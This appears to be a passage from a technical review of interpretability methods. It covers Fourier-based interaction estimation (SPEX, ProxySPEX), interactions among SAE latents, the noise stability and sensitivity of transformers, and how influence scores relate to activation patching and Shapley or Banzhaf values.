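They then examined a hidden layer of networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With more dropout, the search returned smaller sets, and more neurons were redundant with those sets. This is plausible, because a network that often loses neurons during training benefits from keeping copies of the same information. The result also suggests that the filter detects a real property of the layer.

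The largest test used RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned to classify the emotion in a sentence. The search returned sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. Reing and colleagues tested these sets by flipping neurons instead of only ablating them. They set active neurons to zero and inactive ones to their mean activation at every token. On 6,400 sentences from the training set, flipping at least one of the sets changed the classification 32.4 per cent of the time.

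This figure is hard to interpret because the main results include no comparison with random sets of neurons. Trying several sets per sentence also raises the chance that at least one has an effect. If there were 20 sets and each independently changed 2 per cent of decisions, at least one would change the decision on 33 per cent of sentences. The result shows that some of the selected neurons affect the output, but not that the search selects better neurons than chance.

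In 0.96 per cent of cases, flipping an individual neuron and flipping its group had different effects. For one sentence about a horror podcast, flipping neuron 700 changed the predicted emotion, but flipping neurons 436 and 744 as well cancelled that change. Such cases are evidence of interactions, but they occurred only about once for every 34 changed decisions. For most sentences, testing the neurons individually would have led to the same conclusion as testing the groups.

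Activation Spectroscopy selects neurons from recorded activity and then tests them by intervention, whereas methods that estimate the value function use interventions from the start. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes the same two-step practice for SAE latents, which researchers often rank by how their activations vary with a behaviour before steering or ablating the highest-ranked ones.

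### SPEX and ProxySPEX

SPEX estimates the Fourier coefficients of a value function from its outputs on chosen masks. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, designed it for the words, sentences or image patches in a model's input. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few variables. It then searches for the large coefficients as follows:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them by XOR in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. Run the model on each.
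2. Take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. This produces 256 sums, each adding together the coefficients of many different sets. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. Repeat the runs after flipping a fixed selection of variables in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the flipped variables. The signs over several selections identify the set. The selections come from an error-correcting code, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
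4. Do all this for three independent groups of masks. Each identified coefficient can then be removed from the other sums that contain it, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of them.

With its standard settings, SPEX requires about 38,000 masks for 1,000 variables. Kang and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the fit, which is the share of the output's variance that it predicts on new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX was up to about 20 per cent more faithful than methods that score each variable separately.

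*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also tests one of the interactions directly. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people. Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with a synonym made little difference. SPEX found an interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words, the model almost never failed.

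ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs because it also assumes that interactions form a hierarchy, meaning that if a set of variables has a large coefficient, many of its subsets do too. Butler and colleagues tested this with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they removed one variable at a time from its set and calculated how often the smaller set was also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these scores. If the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and the last scores 1/2, because {1} is on the list but {3} is not, so the rate is 7/8. For 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, the rate stayed above 80 per cent. These measurements concern parts of the input, so they do not establish a hierarchy among internal units.

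ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. The fitted function is a sum of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without running the model again. At a split on variable i, the coefficient of a set S that excludes i is half the sum of S's coefficients in the "on" and "off" branches, and the coefficient of S together with i is half their difference.

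The earlier function g = C OR (A AND B) shows how this works. A tree that splits on C first returns 1 if C is on and A AND B if it is off. The "on" branch has only a constant, 1, and the "off" branch is

−1/2 + a/2 + b/2 + ab/2.

The constant term of g is therefore (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4, and the coefficient of C is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. The other coefficients follow in the same way, and all match the expansion of g found earlier.

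ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of all the trees and keeps only the largest ones. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full fit on the sentiment and image-captioning tasks. Putting the retained coefficients into the earlier influence formula gives each variable a score.

This score is the influence in the fitted function, which may differ from the influence in the model. If the fit explains 90 per cent of the variance over random masks, a unit that it leaves out can still have a true influence of up to 10 per cent of the variance. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, make the same criticism of the interactions that ProxySPEX returns. Their method, ProxySHAP, can estimate the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees fail to predict, and add them to the trees' interactions. This correction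 works because the Shapley or Banzhaf interactions of a sum of two functions are the sum of their separate interactions. Influence is calculated from squared effects, so the influence for a sum has an extra term that depends on both functions, and the same correction does not apply directly.

The hierarchy assumption matters more for influence than for the Banzhaf value. In A XOR B, neither variable has an effect on average, so splitting on either one first does not improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed that boosted trees performed poorly on synthetic functions made from ten five-variable interactions and no smaller ones. In such functions, influence detects variables that the Banzhaf value misses, but ProxySPEX may miss them too.

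### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads each. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 of the questions. Measuring it for 5,000 random sets of kept heads took about two and a half hours per group on one graphics processor.

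They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and compared the result with two baselines. The first, LASSO, is a linear regression that pushes many scores to zero. It gives each head a single score, so it cannot represent interactions between heads. The second baseline tried 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size and kept the one with the highest training accuracy. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than either baseline in all three layer groups and at every pruning level tested. In some cases, the pruned model was more accurate than the full model.

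*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises SPEX for being tested on few datasets and for not leading to actions that improve a model. The pruning result partly addresses the second criticism, but it comes from one model and one subject. With 111 questions and accuracy around 70 per cent, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a small advantage could be due to chance.

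Butler and colleagues list influence among the scores that can be calculated from the coefficients, but they chose which heads to remove by searching for the set with the highest predicted accuracy, so the experiment also did not test influence as a way to rank heads. Influence would be a poor guide to which heads to remove, because a head that lowers accuracy by 5 points in every context has the same influence as one that raises it by 5 points, yet only the first should be removed.

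In the early layers, most of the weight in the fitted coefficients was on individual heads. Interactions accounted for more of the weight in deeper layers, and most were between heads in the same layer. The ablation procedure may have created some of these within-layer interactions. After zeroing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining attention output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads were left. Removing one head therefore changed the contributions of the remaining heads in its layer. This rescaling does not explain why interactions grew with depth, because the researchers applied it in the same way to all three groups.

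### Interactions among SAE latents

The closest experiment on SAE latents found the opposite trend with depth. For each prompt, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token. They ablated 384 random subsets of these latents by subtraction, which leaves the reconstruction error in place. They then fitted a model to the results from 256 subsets and tested it on the other 128.

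The measure is the share of the output's variance left unexplained by the best model that adds up a separate effect for each latent. With fair-coin masks, this share equals the Fourier weight on sets of two or more latents, divided by the output's variance. In the main experiments, on three language models and six behaviours, the median share was between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent. Adding a term for each pair of latents usually explained most of this remaining variance.

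The part of a latent's influence that its Banzhaf value leaves out cannot exceed the total weight on sets of two or more latents. Given these figures, that part is at most a few per cent of the variance on a typical prompt. Ranking these latents by influence would therefore give nearly the same order as ranking them by the size of their Banzhaf values, at least among latents with clearly different effects.

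The small share of interactions depends partly on using SAE latents. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that spanned the same space and had the same sum. The unexplained share was higher for the mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 12 per cent for the mixtures and 2 per cent for the latents. An SAE can therefore find directions whose effects add up more simply than those of random directions in the same space.

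Interactions were stronger in earlier layers in eight of nine comparisons. In Mistral-7B, for example, the unexplained share for a name-copying task fell from 18 per cent at layer 8 to 2 per cent at layer 24. The exception was the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, where the share rose from 20 to 26 per cent. The random mixtures showed a similar decline, so part of the trend probably comes from having fewer layers left after the ablation. Influence might therefore add more information in early layers.

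The contrast with the attention heads may be due to the choice of output. Ma and colleagues mostly measured logits and logit differences, whereas Butler and colleagues measured accuracy, which changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. When Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, they found much stronger interactions. They added 16 fixed SAE directions at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. Separate effects left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. This result makes the output measure a likely reason for the contrast, although the experiments also differ because steering adds directions instead of removing active latents.

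Subtracting half of each masked contribution, instead of all of it, lowered the unexplained share in eight of nine tests. Some of the interactions under full ablation may therefore arise because the masks push activations far from their normal values.

Ma and colleagues did not calculate influence, but their setup would make it easy. Sixteen latents have only 65,536 possible masks, so at 1,000 masks a second, an experimenter could try them all in about a minute and calculate every influence exactly.

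### From heads to latents

Applying the same method to all the relevant latents would be a much larger task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses SAEs throughout a model, between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example differ between the clean and corrupted input. Butler and colleagues use 8n · log₂(n) masks in their largest tests, or about 5,000 for 96 heads. The same rule would require 1.1 to 3.7 million masks for these latents. At 1,000 runs a second, one prompt would take between 19 minutes and about an hour. If each mask required answering 120 questions, as in the head experiment, it would take between three weeks and two and a half months on one graphics processor.

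The number of variables alone probably doesn't prevent fitting the trees. Butler and colleagues fitted them to 50,000 variables, using the results of 300,000 previously trained models, to study how training images affect an image classifier. However, they used that fit only to find strong interactions, whereas a ranking by influence needs an accurate estimate for each latent. The formula for the number of masks is also only a rule of thumb. It assumes that the number of important interactions grows in proportion to the number of variables, which nobody has established for latents.

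The value function would also need to change. An attention head is present on every input, so averaging accuracy over many questions gives each head a useful score. But that average would hide the effect of a latent that fires on only a few questions. An experimenter would therefore have to estimate a separate function for each prompt or choose prompts on which the same latents fire.

With SAEs at several layers, removing a latent in an early layer changes which latents fire later. The experimenter must therefore also decide whether keeping a later latent means letting its activation change or fixing it at its original value. Fixing the later activations limits the early latent's influence to the effect that bypasses them, while letting them change also includes its effect through them. Ma and colleagues avoided this choice in their main experiments by ablating at only one layer.

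## Sensitivity and noise stability measured on whole networks

Most measurements of sensitivity and noise stability in neural networks treat the whole network as one function of its input tokens or bits. These measurements show what kind of function a network tends to compute. A latent is an intermediate step in that computation, so the results provide only indirect evidence about latents.

### Transformers' preference for low sensitivity

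*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one token at a time. With random weights, transformers were more biased than LSTMs towards functions with low total influence. During training, both designs learned low-influence functions first, and transformers ended up with less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. On functions that depend on only a few input bits, transformers generalised almost perfectly even when some training labels were wrong, while LSTMs overfitted.

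Parity is the hardest case, because flipping any of its n bits changes the output. A transformer can compute parity with the right weights, but training seldom finds them for long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to two components. Attention takes a weighted average over positions, so flipping one bit usually changes the result by order 1/n. Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, can magnify this difference, but only if it divides by a number close to zero. A slight change to the weights moves that number away from zero and sharply reduces the magnification.

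Hahn and Rofin prove that, for very long inputs and a yes/no output, a tiny random change to a transformer's weights produces an expected squared change in the output of at least the total influence divided by the input length n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. This bound's first term is 1 for parity and tends to zero for majority, whose total influence grows only as √n. The weight settings that make a transformer compute parity are therefore isolated among all possible settings.

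Their experiments fit this account. They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 inputs to random ten-bit functions. Across all inputs, the functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the originals, and more so when there were fewer training examples. The difficulty with parity disappears if the model outputs the running parity after each bit, since each step then depends on only two bits. The theorem covers encoders, in which every position attends to every other. It is not known whether models that attend only to earlier positions have the same limits.

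In 2024, Vasudeva and colleagues extended the idea to inputs that are not binary. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), they found that lower sensitivity is associated with better robustness and flatter minima, which are solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights.

Total influence is an average, so it can hide large differences between inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count the inputs on which no single flip changes the output. Majority has exponentially many of them. Parity has none, and neither does a dictator, because flipping its one relevant bit always matters. They prove that almost every transformer with random weights has at least

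N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such inputs once the length N is large enough, where D is the width and L the number of layers. A Boolean function chosen at random has at least one with a probability of only about 0.63. It follows that a random transformer almost never computes a dictator on very long inputs, even though a dictator's total influence is only 1.

This limit has little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, even though the theory rules out such dependence on a single variable in the limit. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, which Hahn and Rofin give as the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, the formula exceeds the total number of inputs, 2^N, until N reaches about 535, so the theorem cannot take effect on shorter inputs.

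### Random networks of on/off units

Other random networks can be extremely sensitive. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, studied fully connected networks in which each unit outputs the sign of a randomly weighted sum. If a share v of the units in one layer differs between an input and its noisy copy, each unit in the next layer differs with probability

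(2/π) · arcsin(√v).

In a very wide network, flipping 1 per cent of the inputs therefore changes about 6 per cent of the units in the first layer, 16 per cent in the second, 26 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fifth. With more layers, the share approaches one half, at which point the two sets of activations are unrelated. These networks are noise sensitive if their depth grows with their width, however slowly. If their depth is bounded, they are noise stable as long as the step from the last layer to the output is also stable, but the flip rate may have to be very low to leave the output mostly unchanged.

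Structure in the weights can restore stability, as Jonasson and colleagues prove for networks in which units in the same layer have almost identical incoming weights. They also analyse a convolutional network in which each unit takes a majority vote over a small window of the layer below. This network is stable if neighbouring windows are one position apart and sensitive if they are two or more apart.

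The layer-by-layer calculation works equally well if the flips start in a hidden layer, so it also describes noise in internal units. But it assumes random weights, and Jonasson and colleagues did not examine trained networks.

*Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) studies networks whose units send on/off signals and accumulate input over several time steps. It proves that wide random spiking networks are stable on average when up to about √n of the n inputs flip, and that most of their Fourier weight is on sets of at most about √(n log n) inputs. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the second bound is about 72 pixels, so "low degree" here can still mean dozens of variables. Training reduced sensitivity further, more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that the network learned less well.

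### The influence of single tokens

Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, measured how much language models depend on individual input tokens. A model represents each token as a vector of continuous values, which cannot be flipped like a bit, so the researchers used geometric influence, the average absolute value of the output's derivative with respect to an input. They calculated it for each of 256 token positions in GPT-2, Gemma-2B and RoBERTa.

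Only 5 to 10 positions each had at least a tenth of the total influence. Haris and colleagues contrast this with the 1,024 that Friedgut's junta theorem would allow. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the input has only 256 positions and at most ten can each hold a tenth of the total. Influence is still concentrated, since five such positions hold at least half of it, compared with 2 per cent if all positions had equal shares. Every position had some influence, so the models are not exact juntas of their input.

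The first and last positions were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues connect this with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention. Each position's score is averaged over inputs, so a high score for the first position may have little to do with the word there. A decisive word that appears in a different place in each text would not stand out. A derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change, and it can be near zero even when replacing the whole word would change the answer.

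Haris and colleagues also compared layers and attention heads. Gemma had one very influential middle layer, and deep models often had layers with very little influence on the output. These comparisons come closer to measuring internal components, but they do not separate the features within a layer.

### From noise stability to low degree

Haris and colleagues prefer noise stability to total influence as a measure of simplicity, partly because it also works for continuous inputs. For these, the noise changes each input x to ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where z is a fresh Gaussian random number, and Hermite polynomials replace products of on/off variables. The formula for stability has the same form, but the degree now also counts powers of a single variable, so a high degree doesn't necessarily mean that many variables interact.

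High stability limits the weight at high degree. Let τ be the share of a function's total weight at degree T or above. Noise preserves at most all of the weight below degree T, and at most a fraction ρ^T of the rest. Divided by the total weight, which is the squared norm of the function, the stability is therefore at most

(1 − τ) + ρ^T · τ = 1 − (1 − ρ^T) · τ.

If the stability is at least 1 − δ times the squared norm, it follows that

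τ ≤ δ / (1 − ρ^T).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.02, for example, at most 2.5 per cent of the weight is at degree 15 or above. Haris and colleagues compared limits of this kind with limits calculated from total influence, for inputs of 256 tokens:

| Model | Limit on the share of weight at degree 15 or above, from noise stability | The same limit, from total influence |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
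| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The limits from noise stability are tighter for all four models, but they are still upper limits, not measurements of the spectra. They are also shares of the squared norm, which includes the constant term, so a large average output can make any function look simple. For example, the function 10 plus the parity of 15 variables has less than 1 per cent of its weight at degree 15, even though its only non-constant term has that degree.

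This may matter for GPT-2. The standard limit from total influence, as a share of the squared norm, is the total influence divided by 15. If the 0.003 figure comes from this limit, GPT-2's total influence is 0.045 of the squared norm. Variance never exceeds total influence, so at least 95 per cent of the weight would be on the constant term.

Subtracting the average output first avoids the problem. All the remaining weight is at degree 1 or above, and noise preserves at most a fraction ρ of it. The same argument then gives

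τ ≤ (ρ − s) / (ρ − ρ^T),

where s is the stability of the centred function divided by its variance, and τ is now a share of the variance. For the earlier function g = C OR (A AND B) at ρ = 0.8, s is about 0.749. At most 32 per cent of the variance can then be at degree 2 or above, and the true share is 27 per cent. Without centring, the limit is 65 per cent of the total weight, compared with a true share of 25 per cent.

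High stability does not show that a function depends mainly on a few variables, even after centring. The average of 256 independent inputs has degree 1, so no centred function is more stable, but all 256 inputs have the same influence. Haris and colleagues introduced noise stability partly because total influence fails to explain why a few tokens dominate, but noise stability alone does not explain it either.

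Predicting the stability of a deep network from its layers is also difficult. Haris and colleagues derived formulas for single layers and chained them, without accounting for how each layer changes the distribution of activations. For transformers, the chained formula predicted that stability would settle above zero, but stability fell to zero in some of their simulations.

### Training for stability

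Haris and colleagues then rewarded stability during training. At each step, the model processes a training input X and a noisy copy Y in which random tokens replace some of the originals. The loss includes a reward proportional to

Σ M(X)ᵢ · M(Y)ᵢ,

where M(X)ᵢ and M(Y)ᵢ are the probabilities that the model assigns to answer i on the two inputs.

Two of the tasks Haris and colleagues used are known for grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples after a long period without progress. Vasudeva and colleagues had already used average sensitivity to track progress towards grokking. On addition modulo 113, the reward cut the training needed from about 4,500 steps to 3,300. Haris and colleagues call this a 36 per cent acceleration, although the number of steps fell by 27 per cent. On parities of two or three bits with noisy labels, they report a speed-up of about 35 per cent.

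The number of steps needed to reach 70 per cent accuracy in next-token prediction on Wikipedia text fell from 4,000 to 1,000. The model had only four layers, activation vectors of 30 numbers and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it was trained on only 1,000 examples, so the result may not carry over to models large enough to be useful.

It is also unclear whether stability caused the speed-up. The reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on the same answer for both inputs, so it favours confident predictions as well as stable ones. In the addition task, the noise left both numbers unchanged only about 39 per cent of the time. In most of the other cases the two inputs had different correct answers, so rewarding agreement worked against accuracy. Comparing the method with a reward for confidence alone would help separate the effects of confidence and stability.

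Without the reward, stability on the parity task started high and fell towards the target function's low stability well before the error on new examples dropped. So a fall in stability can be a sign that a model is about to generalise.

### Learning from noisy inputs

A preference for simple functions can also lead a model to learn the wrong function. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on inputs with randomly flipped bits, but with labels computed from the original bits, and then tested them on clean inputs.

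Suppose the label is A AND B, and each bit flips with probability 0.3. Even when both bits appear to be on, the probability that both were originally on is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the most accurate prediction is "off" for every input. This constant function has no influential variables, although A and B each have influence 1/2 in the true function.

In general, the best predictor averages the true function over the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, which shrinks the function's high-degree terms. For a random function of n bits, with n large, a flip rate of 10 per cent lowers the expected total influence from 0.5n to about 0.43n. Parity and majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because their best predictor is still the true function. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy inputs, more reliably than LSTMs did. On 3,200 random functions of five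 to eight relevant bits, transformers generally failed to learn the true function, although their accuracy on noisy data was close to the best possible.

The simpler function also fits the noisy data better, so these failures alone do not prove a preference for simplicity. Peters and colleagues therefore constructed a case in which a much less sensitive function was only negligibly more accurate on noisy data than the true one. Transformers still learned the less sensitive function. They could learn the true function when the loss penalised low sensitivity, but only for a narrow range of penalty strengths. LSTMs also failed to learn the true function, instead memorising the training data.

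A variable that matters in the task can therefore have little or no influence in the trained network. Peters and colleagues note that many of these effects require high noise rates, which natural data may not have.

### From inputs to latents

Low sensitivity to inputs does not guarantee that the output has low degree in the latents, though it makes this plausible, because the layers that read the latents are built like the rest of the network. Suppose nine latents copy nine input bits, and a tenth is the XOR of those nine bits and one further bit, x. If the output is the parity of all ten latents, the nine bits cancel and the output is x. Over the input bits it has degree 1 and total influence 1, but over the latents it has degree 10 and total influence 10. Conversely, if one latent computes the parity of the entire input and the output copies it, the output is as sensitive to the input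 as possible but depends on a single latent.

The mechanism behind transformers' low sensitivity may not extend to latents either. Attention dilutes one token among many positions, but latents at the same position belong to the same activation vector. Apart from magnification by layer normalisation, the inequality that Kövér and colleagues use gives a bound on a token's effect at other positions that shrinks as 1/N, but the bound at the token's own position does not shrink. The inequality therefore gives no reason to expect small effects from ablating latents at the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

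Ma and colleagues found that the effects of 16 latents are mostly additive, which is more direct evidence of low degree. The centred inequality would allow a similar test on far more latents. An experimenter would run the model on pairs of random ablation masks, estimate the noise stability of the value function, and use it to bound the share of variance from high-order interactions.

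## How influence compares with activation patching

Activation patching usually tests a unit in a single context. The rest of the model stays clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. Influence averages over many contexts, each with a random set of the other units ablated. Both measurements can be computed from the same function, which shows where they agree and where each fails.

### One slope, several scores

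The value function v(S) gives the output when the experimenter keeps the units in S and ablates the others. Suppose the experimenter instead keeps each unit i with its own probability pᵢ, independently of the rest. The expected output is then

V(p₁, …, pₙ) = Σ v(S) · P(S),

where the sum runs over all sets S. P(S) is the probability of keeping exactly the units in S, which is the product of pⱼ over the units in S and 1 − pⱼ over the others. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced V, called the multilinear extension, to study coalitions of players. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses it to explain model predictions.

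V is linear in each pᵢ, so its slope in pᵢ is simply V with pᵢ = 1 minus V with pᵢ = 0. This is the expected effect of keeping unit i instead of ablating it, given the keep-probabilities of the other units. Depending on where the slope is measured, it equals a different score:

- With all probabilities at 1, it is v(all units) − v(all units except i), the effect of noising unit i.
- With all probabilities at 0, it is v(only i) − v(no units), the effect of denoising unit i.
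- With all probabilities at 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value.
- Averaged over all points where the probabilities share one value t between 0 and 1, it is the Shapley value.

For the earlier function g = C OR (A AND B), with outputs of 0 and 1, the extension is V = c + ab − abc, where a, b and c are the probabilities of keeping A, B and C. The slopes are 1 − ab for C, b(1 − c) for A and a(1 − c) for B.

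| Unit | Noising | Denoising | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Noising A, B or C alone has no effect, because either C or the pair A and B is enough to preserve the output. Denoising them one at a time reveals only C, because A and B have no effect without each other. A researcher who ran both experiments would still miss A and B, although the output depends on both whenever C is ablated. The Shapley values add up to 1, the total effect of ablating everything, while the Banzhaf values add up to 5/4.

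For a monotone yes/no function such as g, influence equals both the Banzhaf value and the slope at every shared keep-probability, or keep-rate. For a real-valued output, influence at a keep-rate of 1 is the square of half the noising effect, because there is only one context. It therefore ranks units by the size of that effect.

In A XOR B, patching in either direction detects A even though its Banzhaf value is 0. The slope for A is 1 − 2b, which is −1 under noising and +1 under denoising. These opposite slopes cancel only in averages such as the Banzhaf and Shapley values. The influence of A is 1 at every keep-rate.

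### When the match is exact

Patching effects equal these slopes only if the value function also replaces activations with those from the corrupted prompt. Zero ablation can give a different result. On "The teachers", zeroing a latent that fires only on singular nouns does nothing, but noising with activations from "The teacher" switches that latent on and may change the model's answer. Noising has no effect on a latent that fires equally on both prompts, even if setting it to zero would break the behaviour.

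Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that neither the patching effect nor the ablation effect of a component bounds the other. In the paper's idealised model, each component adds a contribution to the output. Patching a component shifts the output in proportion to the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, while ablating it shifts the output in proportion to the activation itself. Suppose two latents each have activation 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the model answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 3. Copying either latent's clean value into the corrupted run raises the sum from 2 to 5 and flips the answer. Zeroing either latent doesn't change the answer in either run, since the sum falls from 8 to 4 in the clean run and from 2 to 1 in the corrupted one.

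For denoising, an exact match also requires that the units together carry everything relevant that differs between the prompts, because the corrupted run corrupts whatever the list of units leaves out, such as an SAE's reconstruction error. The units should also be in the same layer, because an ordinary denoising patch lets later units respond to the restored one, whereas v(only i) holds them at their corrupted values.

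### Attribution patching

Noising takes one run per unit, which is slow for millions of latents. Attribution patching approximates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation, from clean to corrupted, by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. It needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass.

The gradient is also a slope, but with respect to the unit's activation rather than its keep-probability. A keep-probability of 0.9 means the unit has its full activation in nine runs out of ten. The gradient measures the effect of a very small change in the activation within a single run. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as the activation does, then stays at 1 for larger activations. If the clean activation is 2, zeroing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is zero.

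Averaging the gradient along a straight line from the replacement value to the clean one corrects the estimate in this example. The gradient is 1 on the half of the line from 0 to 1 and 0 on the other half, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the true effect of 1. This method is called integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies it with the Aumann-Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities.

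The approximation can be poor in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared it with patching on connections between components and found that it explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects. According to *AtP* (2024), an important unit can also look unimportant when its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers cancel. The paper's remedy, GradDrop, recomputes the scores with the gradient blocked at one later layer at a time. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

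*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that redundancy within an attention head can make both the gradient and the actual patch misleading. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to three positions, and the first two contain the same information. If the experimenter removes the first position, the second position's weight rises to 0.82, because the weights must still add up to 1. The head now receives 82 per cent of its input from the shared information, down from 90 per cent, although it has lost one of its two main sources.

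### Where influence fails

Influence detects both inputs of a two-input OR gate, but it misses units that have many duplicates. If an output is on when at least one of m identical units is on, a unit is pivotal only when all the others are off. With fair coins, this has probability 1/2^(m−1), or 1/512 for ten units. An experiment that estimates influence to within 0.01 could not distinguish that value from zero. Denoising still gives each of the ten units the maximum score of 1, and each unit's Shapley value is 1/10.

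Lowering the keep-rate raises the measured influence of the copies but lowers that of units that work only together. At keep-rate p, each unit is pivotal with probability (1 − p)⁹ in an OR of ten units and p⁹ in an AND of ten units.

| Keep-rate | Pivot probability in an OR of ten | Pivot probability in an AND of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.000000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.000000001 | 0.39 |
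| Average over all rates (Shapley value) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

High keep-rates, which leave the model close to its normal state, are therefore the worst for finding redundancy. The Shapley value does not require choosing a rate, but for the OR gate, 89 per cent of it comes from keep-rates below 0.2, so it depends mainly on states in which most of the copies are ablated. It also shrinks as copies are added, so each of 1,000 copies would have a Shapley value of only 0.001.

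How the slope changes with the keep-rate shows whether the gate is an AND or an OR, which a Shapley value of 1/10 does not. As the keep-rate rises, the slope falls for redundant units, rises for units that have an effect only together, and stays constant for a unit whose effect adds to the rest. In g, the slope for C falls from 1 to 0, while the slope for A rises from 0 to 1/4 and then falls to 0, because A has an effect only with B but is redundant with C. Plotting influence at several keep-rates would therefore be more informative than reporting it at one.

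When there are few units, an experimenter can try every combination. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calculates Shapley values for the three inputs of an attention head: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. Each input can be clean or corrupted, so there are eight combinations.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses random masks for a stricter test. It divides a network's weights into components and requires every set that includes the important ones to reproduce the output. During training, the method checks this by randomly scaling down the less important components. If ten components are redundant copies, any one of them passes the test, so the method could label one as important and the other nine as unnecessary. The result is a valid minimal explanation, but it leaves out the other components that can support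 the behaviour.

### Interaction terms in patching effects

Most evidence on how these problems affect patching comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Name Mover heads copy the correct name to the output. Earlier heads detect the repeated name, and S-Inhibition heads use this information to make the Name Movers attend less to it. Backup Name Movers can take over if the experimenter removes the main ones, and Negative Name Movers lower the correct name's logit.

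Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the patched component as one unit and everything that bypasses it as a second. With two units, the difference between the slopes at the two ends is a single interaction term:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction,

where

interaction = v(both clean) − v(only component clean) − v(only bypass clean) + v(neither clean).

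Under this convention, a positive interaction resembles an AND gate and a negative one resembles an OR gate.

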